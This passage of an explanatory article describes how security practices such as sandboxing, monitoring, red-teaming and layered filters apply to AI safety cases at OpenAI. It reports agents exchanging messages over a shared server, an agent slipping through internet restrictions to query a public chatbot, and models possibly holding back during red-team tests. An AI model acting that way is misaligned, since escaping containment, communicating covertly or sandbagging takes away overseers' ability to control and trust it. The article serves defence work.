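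A safety case is also only as strong as the science behind it. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, says the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed. For now a safety case has to rest mostly on containment, and OpenAI says it relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training. Once a model goes to employees and customers, it needs real access to be useful, so the case depends more on the model's alignment, which is the hardest part to support with evidence.

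### Methods that carry over

Limits on access carry over best from software security, because they work whether the cause of an incident is an attacker, a careless user or the model. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes inside virtual machines, on clusters cut off from the internet. According to Help Net Security, it has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, a sensible step after agents used a shared server to exchange messages. Such limits can still fail, as they did in September, when an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

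Logging has to cover more than before, but it needs no new principle. Until August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. It has since extended monitoring to more work that involves tools, so it relies less on correctly predicting where problems will start.

Security teams have long hired people to attack their systems, and this practice also carries over to AI. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out of their sandboxes and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The new difficulty is that a model might hold back during the exercise, so human attackers and ordinary scanning tools are still worth using alongside it.

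Layers of defence help for the same reason as in software, as long as they don't all rely on the same model's judgment. If the email assistant's filter and monitor both use language models to read messages, the same wording might get past both, so the team also needs a rule in ordinary code that blocks emails to new outside addresses.
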